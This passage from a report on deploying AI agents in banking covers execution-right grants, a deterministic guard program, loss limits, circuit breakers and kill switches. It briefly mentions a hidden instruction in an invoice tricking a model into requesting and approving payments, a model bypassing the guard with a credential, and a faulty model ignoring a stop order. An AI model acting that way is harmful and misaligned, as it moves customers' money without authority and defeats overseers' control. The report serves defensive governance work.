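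### What law firms infer

The OCC says its framework sets no expectations for banks, but law firms advise banks to prepare for it. Jones Day regards it as a preview of how examiners will evaluate banks under existing standards. An article in the National Law Review notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework for self-assessment, but still advises them to pay close attention to it when designing compliance programmes.

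These predictions are reasonable, since examiners with a list of 16 components will probably ask about some of them, and a bank that has thought about the answers will have an easier time. But law firms also earn money by helping banks prepare, which gives them a reason to make a voluntary document sound important. A small bank could waste a lot of effort by turning every "may" in the framework into a checklist item.

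Crowell & Moring's argument about liability is stronger. They point out that binding law already covers many higher-tier uses, such as moving money, deciding on credit and communicating with customers. If an agent gives a customer the wrong interest rate, consumer protection law may apply regardless of the framework. A bank with limited time should start with these uses.

### Whether a bank needs a shadow period or formal approval

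The April guidance, the OCC's framework and the FSB's practices contain no enforceable requirements, so they can't require a shadow period. The MAS guidelines can't create a legal duty by themselves. A supervisor could still ask an individual bank for a trial, particularly before the bank lets an agent release payments.

The 2011 guidance came closer to describing a shadow run. It recommended "parallel outcomes analysis" when a bank adjusted a model, which meant testing the forecasts of both the original and adjusted versions against what happened. If the adjusted version didn't do better, the agencies thought it probably needed more work before it replaced the original. The agencies have now withdrawn this guidance.

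The word "approval" has two meanings in these texts. The FSB's triggers concern approval of a single action, such as one payment to a new payee. Approval of a system means permission to start using it. A bank can have either without the other. It might approve an agent for live use on condition that a person approves each payment, or let an agent act alone after a committee has approved the system once.

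For systems, the OCC refers to the bank's own approval. Morrison Foerster report that governance may include "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates", which are points where someone must approve the system before it moves to the next stage. Mayer Brown quote a more specific suggestion, that a use approved for internal research may need more review before it becomes "customer-facing or decision-relevant". This closely fits the move from a silent run to advisory use, because a score becomes relevant to decisions on the day analysts can see it, even if the model still can't act on a payment.

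Neither passage requires the OCC's permission. Of the rules discussed so far, only the EU's conditions for real-world testing of high-risk systems involve approval by an authority, and they probably don't cover a truly silent run.

A bank's own decisions can still make a model's shadow status matter in an examination. Suppose a committee approves a generative model only for a silent run, and on day 20 a manager starts showing its recommendations to the fraud desk. Although no supervisor required the silent run, the desk is now using the model outside its approved purpose, and an examiner may treat that as a control failure even if every recommendation was right.

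## How execution rights are granted, limited and withdrawn

After a successful shadow run, the bank still has to decide how much power to give the model. It can limit the damage from a wrong answer by granting small powers one at a time and making each one easy to take back.

### Gates between advice and action

In *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, a speech he gave as acting head of the OCC, Michael Hsu (2024) divided AI adoption into three phases. AI first provides information for people to consider ("input"), then helps them do more and work faster ("co-pilot"), and finally carries out decisions itself ("agent"). Hsu wanted banks to put a gate between phases and open it only when the right controls were in place and it was clear who was accountable.

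The phases come from the history of trading. Computers first showed traders prices and forecasts, then guided their trades, and eventually traded by themselves. That last step greatly increased the danger of flash crashes (sudden collapses in prices), and preventing them took far more sophisticated controls than a trader reading a screen had needed.

Hsu wanted banks to choose the gates in advance because competition makes it hard to see when growth should pause. Between 2002 and 2005, trading in some derivatives grew faster than dealers could confirm the trades by hand, so unconfirmed trades piled up. Firms put off fixes partly because they feared losing business if they slowed trading.

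In this report's terms, the first two phases are advisory and only the third involves an execution right. A single approval step before the third phase is too crude, because it doesn't distinguish the right to release a $400 payment from the right to release a payment of any size.

### What a grant should specify

A bank can instead make a series of separate grants. Each names the action, the amount, the customers, the duration and the person accountable. The invented bank's first three might be:

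| Action | Amount | Customers | Duration | Accountable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show recommendations to the fraud desk | Any | All | 90 days | Head of the fraud desk |
| Place a hold for up to two hours | Up to $10,000 | Personal customers | 60 days | Head of the fraud desk |
| Release a held payment | Up to $500, and at most 20 payments an hour | Personal customers paying someone they have paid before | 30 days | Head of payments |

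The first grant needs its own decision because it ends the silent run, even though it gives the model no execution right. The bank grants the right to place holds before the right to lift them because staff can undo a hold more easily than a release. Success with one grant is evidence for the next, but the bank still has to decide on each separately, since a model that places holds well may be poor at judging when to lift them.

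The expiry date matters because trials tend to continue until somebody objects. With an expiry date, the model's right to execute decisions ends unless somebody renews it.

Hsu argues that accountability works best when the people who answer for an outcome can also affect it. The head of payments should therefore be able to stop the model without asking anyone. Hsu illustrates unclear accountability with Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed. Hsu thought the airline's argument revealed a management problem, because a company can find out who caused a faulty web page but may struggle to do the same for a supplier's chatbot.

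### Keeping authorisation outside the model

If a model can both propose a payment and approve it, one mistake is enough to send the money. *Governance Before Action* (Sprung, 2026) therefore separates a model's recommendation from a "determination", which is the institution's own decision that an action may go ahead. Even a very confident recommendation does not count as a determination. Sprung founded a company that is developing software of this kind, has a patent pending, and claims no results showing that the design works better than others. The argument for separation doesn't depend on such results, because if a hidden instruction in an invoice can trick a model into requesting a payment, it can probably trick the same model into approving one.

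Sprung points to a case study from the Financial Stability Board's draft, in which an AI agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud and the bank's analysts approve each rule before use. This is a good place for human judgement because an analyst can spend a day on a rule that will apply to thousands of payments, but only a minute or two on each payment.

VeriWeave Govern, the control program by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, makes its final decisions without a language model and gives one of three answers:

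- **Deny**, if any rule that applies forbids the action.
- **Review**, if a rule requires a person's approval, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule applies.
- **Allow**, in all other cases.

A rule that forbids an action overrides any number of rules that permit it. Suppose the invented bank's model asks to release a $480 payment. The program finds the grant that covers the request, then checks the amount, the number of releases in the past hour and whether the customer has paid this person before. If the customer has reported her phone stolen, a rule forbids the release. If the list of earlier payees is unavailable, the program sends the request to an analyst. The model could avoid all these checks if it had a credential and a route that bypassed the program.

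In a test on 60,000 invented cases, the program allowed no action that it should have denied or sent for review. Without the evidence requirement, it wrongly allowed 29 per cent of cases. But the researchers had written the correct answers using the same kind of rules that the program enforces, so it was bound to do well.

A second test used 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian rules, and two people judged the cases independently. The program again did not wrongly allow any action, but it needlessly sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions for review. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, also did not wrongly allow any action and made only four mistakes in total.

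This result weakens the case for keeping language models away from authorisation. But only 70 of the cases called for denial or review, so even a perfect record can't rule out an error rate of about 4 per cent for either system. Gemma also wasn't tested on the cases designed to trick the program. The better reason to prefer a deterministic program is that a bank can test it thoroughly and replay its decisions later.

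The program can't verify that the model's judgement is right. If a thief has taken over the account of someone the customer often pays, a fraudulent $480 payment to that account will pass every check.

### Running the guard program in shadow

The guard program can also have faults, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest introducing it in four stages. In the first stage, it only records the proposed actions. In the second, it decides on each action without enforcing the decision, and reviewers examine where its decisions differ from existing practice. In the third, it enforces clear permissions and prohibitions for actions the bank understands well. In the fourth, the bank extends the program to other actions, once it knows how many reviews to expect and how to handle incidents.

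The program blocks nothing in the first two stages, so a bank should either complete them while the agent is still in shadow or advisory use, or test the program on releases by staff.

Suppose staff release 480 payments a day and the program would have sent 180 of them for review, the same share of acceptable actions that it sent for review in the 150-case test. At two minutes each, the reviews would take six hours a day. The bank can look for the missing rule or data before anyone has to do these reviews. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that too many needless reviews can lead staff to bypass the program or approve requests mechanically.

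The bank can test rule changes the same way. Before raising the release limit from $500 to $1,000, it can run old requests under both limits and list every decision that changes. If the new limit would have allowed 300 more releases, staff can examine those payments.

### Adjusting authority as evidence changes

The guard program enforces a grant, but someone still has to decide how large the grant should be. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a formula for blending the AI's recommendation with that of a process the organisation has already validated:

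*action taken = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × validated process's recommendation*

The weight *α* runs from 0, where the AI's recommendation has no effect, to 1, where it alone determines the allocation. If the AI recommends holding 80 per cent of a portfolio in shares, the validated process recommends 40 per cent and *α* is 0.25, the portfolio holds 50 per cent in shares.

The policy chooses the weight by setting the expected gain against several costs, including a measure that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

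*Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C*

Here *H* is uncertainty about current conditions on a scale from 0 to 1, *D* is how sharply beliefs have just changed, and *C* is the expected harm. Suppose a bank is 90 per cent sure its model is reliable, and estimates the harm at 1 if the model is reliable and 10 if it isn't. While the bank's beliefs are stable, the measure is about 0.9. If new errors cut its confidence to 60 per cent, the measure rises to about 5.9 and the policy shifts weight back to the validated process.

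One flaw in Belief-at-Risk is that it would be zero if the bank became certain that the model was unreliable, because *H* would be zero. The policy would then have to reduce the model's authority on other grounds, such as its past accuracy.

Dixon tested the policy on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each kind of AI:

| Simulated AI | Yearly growth, validated process alone | Yearly growth, AI alone | Yearly growth, Dixon's policy | Largest fall, AI alone | Largest fall, Dixon's policy |
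|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% | 34.8% | 12.5% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.1% | 9.9% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 14.5% | 10.1% |

The policy gave good protection against an AI that started well and then failed. Its caution reduced yearly growth by nearly 3 percentage points when the AI was perfect. When the AI was bad, ignoring it would have been even better than following the policy.

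Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones. The policy scored highest for three of the four kinds of AI, but when the AI was consistently poor, a rule that pulled decisions towards the validated process scored highest. The scoring favoured Dixon's policy because it penalised much the same risks that the policy is meant to limit. On investment return relative to risk, the policy only tied on average rank with a rule based on the AI's own reported confidence.

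A bank can't release a quarter of a payment, so it would have to use the weight differently, perhaps to set the hourly limit on releases. The bank should also allow the formula to reduce the model's authority but not increase it. If the formula could raise the limit by itself, the model would pass through Hsu's gates without human approval.

### Matching authority to consequences

Sisodia proposes a simpler method, a matrix for deciding what kind of authority a task allows:

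| | Weak independent checks | Strong independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| **More serious or harder to reverse** | People decide, and AI mainly finds and summarises material | AI may prepare the action, and a person signs off |
| **Less serious or easier to reverse** | People check AI output before using it | AI carries out selected actions within limits |

The matrix sorts actions by how much harm they could do, as the OCC's tiers do, and also by whether the bank can check the result independently. Refusing a loan belongs in the top left because the refusal matters to the applicant and the bank never learns whether she would have repaid. The $250,000 wire belongs in the top right because the bank can confirm it by calling the company. Holding a small payment belongs in the bottom right because the customer can vouch for the payment and staff can lift the hold.

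The $480 release is harder to place in the matrix because it is small but hard to reverse. The matrix puts both properties on the same axis and has no rule for which should take priority. Sisodia presents the matrix as a synthesis of existing research and leaves later studies to test whether such measures predict safe use.

The two proposals can work together. The matrix can set the maximum authority for a task, and the model's results can determine how much of that authority the model has each month.

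### Limiting the possible loss

Before making a grant, the bank should work out the most it could lose:

*maximum loss = actions per hour × value per action × hours until stopped*

The third grant allows 20 releases an hour of up to $500 each. If all of them are wrong and the bank takes two hours to stop the model, it loses up to 20 × $500 × 2 = $20,000.

The guard program can enforce the first two numbers, but the third depends on how quickly someone notices the fault and acts. If the fault starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours pass and the maximum loss rises to $620,000. The bank can avoid this by also limiting the total number of releases. If the grant lapses after 40 releases and someone must check a sample before renewing it, a fault can cost at most $20,000 between checks, however far apart they are.

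The limits have to apply to all copies of the model together. If each copy counted separately towards a limit of 20 payments an hour, five copies could release 100. The bank also needs a daily limit for each payee, because a thief could split a $5,000 payment into ten payments of $500 to stay under a per-payment limit.

The formula covers only the value of the payments, not compensation, fines or the harm to a customer whose money is gone. It can also lead a bank to underestimate slow failures. Meghji argues in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code* that the worst case is a model that drifts and makes slightly wrong decisions for months without anyone noticing. Wrongly releasing one $500 payment a day costs $90,000 over 180 days. Being able to stop the model quickly doesn't help if nobody knows it needs stopping, so the bank also has to keep checking outcomes.

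### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that stops a system when a measured limit is crossed. The invented bank's model normally holds 0.5 per cent of payments, or about 25 in every 5,000. A circuit breaker could suspend the model's right to place holds once it has held more than 100 of the last 5,000 payments. If a broken data feed made the model hold every payment, the breaker would trip after about 75 more payments, or just over a minute at the bank's average rate. A share of payments works better here than an hourly count, because holds cluster before cut-off times.

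Wrong releases are harder to catch this way because fraud reports arrive late, so the bank must rely on indirect signs. If the guard program usually denies 2 per cent of the model's requests and suddenly denies 20 per cent, it is probably because the model or its data has changed or someone is trying to manipulate the model.

### Kill switches

A kill switch lets a person stop the model immediately. It should work by withdrawing the model's permission in the guard program, since a faulty model may not follow an instruction to stop. It should also cancel any authorisations the model hasn't used yet. Separate switches for holds and releases are useful, because staff might hesitate to stop bad releases if doing so also removed the model's protection against fraud.

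Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a bank must decide before an incident who has the authority to shut a model off, because a model can repeat a fault across thousands of decisions before anyone sees the pattern. The invented bank needs someone with that authority on every shift. It should also make clear that nobody will get into trouble for a false alarm. A false alarm that stops releases for two hours delays at most 40 small payments.

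Many banks may not be ready to shut off an AI model. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software and services, surveyed 230 US banking professionals, from community banks to institutions with more than $50 billion in assets. About 34 per cent said kill-switch protocols were the part of incident response their institution was least prepared for, and about 38 per cent named reporting an AI failure to regulators.

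The two figures add up to the 72 per cent in the headline of Crosman (2026), *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, but the headline overstates the finding. The survey counted people rather than banks, and they reported where their institutions were least prepared, so it doesn't show how many banks lack a kill switch. Some respondents may consider the kill switch a weak point even though their bank has one, while others may work at a bank without one but be more worried about reporting.

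### Fallback and drills

Payments keep arriving after the bank stops the model, so the process it replaced has to take over. If the model had been releasing 480 payments a day and each takes two minutes to review, the bank would need two people working full eight-hour shifts. It can't rely on this fallback if it has moved those people to other jobs.

The bank can keep the old fraud rules running silently beside the live model, the reverse of the original shadow run, to check whether the model is still better. Someone has to update the rules as fraudsters change their methods. Staff also need practice, since Sisodia warns that people who have never done a task may be least capable when they have to supervise it. The bank could send them a random tenth of the releases (48 a day).

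Only a drill will show whether these controls work. In a survey of 950 business executives by the consultancy Grant Thornton (2026), banks were more likely than any other industry to say their AI controls were untested. The bank can feed a fault into a copy of the system on a Sunday night and time the response. If staff take 50 minutes to notice, 40 to reach someone with authority and 30 to stop the model, the total matches the two hours assumed in the loss formula. If the drill takes five hours, the maximum loss is $50,000, and the bank should lower the limits until its response is faster.

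### Returning to advisory use after a change

The bank's confidence in the model comes from testing one version of it, so each grant of execution rights should name that version, along with its prompt and tools. The guard program can then reject requests from any other version. A new version starts in shadow or advisory use without anyone having to withdraw a right.

If every update led to a month of advisory use, a model that changed every three weeks, like Nubank's customer-service agent, would never leave advisory use. The bank can instead let the old version keep acting within the rights it was granted while the new one runs beside it in shadow. This requires the supplier to keep the old version available. If the supplier withdraws it at short notice, the new version should be limited to advisory use until it has passed the tests.

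The tests can be shorter for a small change. If the bank corrects the wording of a prompt, it might rerun several thousand stored cases and examine every changed decision. For a new underlying model, the bank also needs fresh live cases, because the model may fail on cases that the old one handled easily. If the bank restores the grant, it can start with a lower limit, such as five releases an hour, and return to 20 after a few weeks.

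### When gates become a formality

Gates can become a formality. By the time a committee meets, the bank may have spent a year and several million dollars on the model, and competitors may already be using something similar. Hsu's own account of competitive pressure suggests that a committee will struggle to refuse.

Setting the criteria in advance helps because the committee then has to explain in the validation file why it approved a model that missed them. A bank can also check how often its committee refuses applications. If one application in five deserved refusal and the committee caught them all, it would approve 12 in a row only about 7 per cent of the time. A long run of approvals may therefore be a sign of carelessness, but it could also mean that weak applications never reach the committee. The bank could test whether the committee is careless by submitting an application with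 a required test missing, just as it plants wrong recommendations to check its reviewers.

None of this will stop senior managers who are determined to launch, but the guard program will still limit the possible loss. A bad approval of the third grant puts $20,000 at risk between checks instead of the bank's whole payment flow.

### The cost of waiting

Too much caution also costs money. In the invented bank's shadow run, the model's missed frauds and wrongful holds would have cost $18,200 a day less than those of the old rules. If live use matched those results, a 60-day shadow run would forgo about $1.1 million in savings, and each extra month would forgo another $546,000. Half of the respondents in Grant Thornton's survey said that governance and compliance barriers had contributed to AI projects underperforming or failing. Grant Thornton, which advises companies on governance, recommends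 better-tested controls.

Delay can hurt customers too. A bank's chief executive told Hsu that his team had found an AI method that could safely give credit cards to a significant portion of the applicants its standard process had refused. The bank couldn't easily explain the AI's decisions, and American lenders must give reasons for refusals. Hsu doubted that wider access to credit could make up for decisions whose fairness was uncertain. But the delay also denies credit to people who would have repaid.

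The best response is to make the early grants small. Most of the hypothetical bank's expected savings come from holding fraudulent payments, so it can get some of those savings from the second grant without letting the model release any payments. Small grants also produce evidence that a longer shadow run can't, such as how customers react to holds and how fraudsters adapt. Before extending a shadow run, the bank should write down what it expects to learn. If it can't name anything worth $546,000, it should make the next grant or drop the model.
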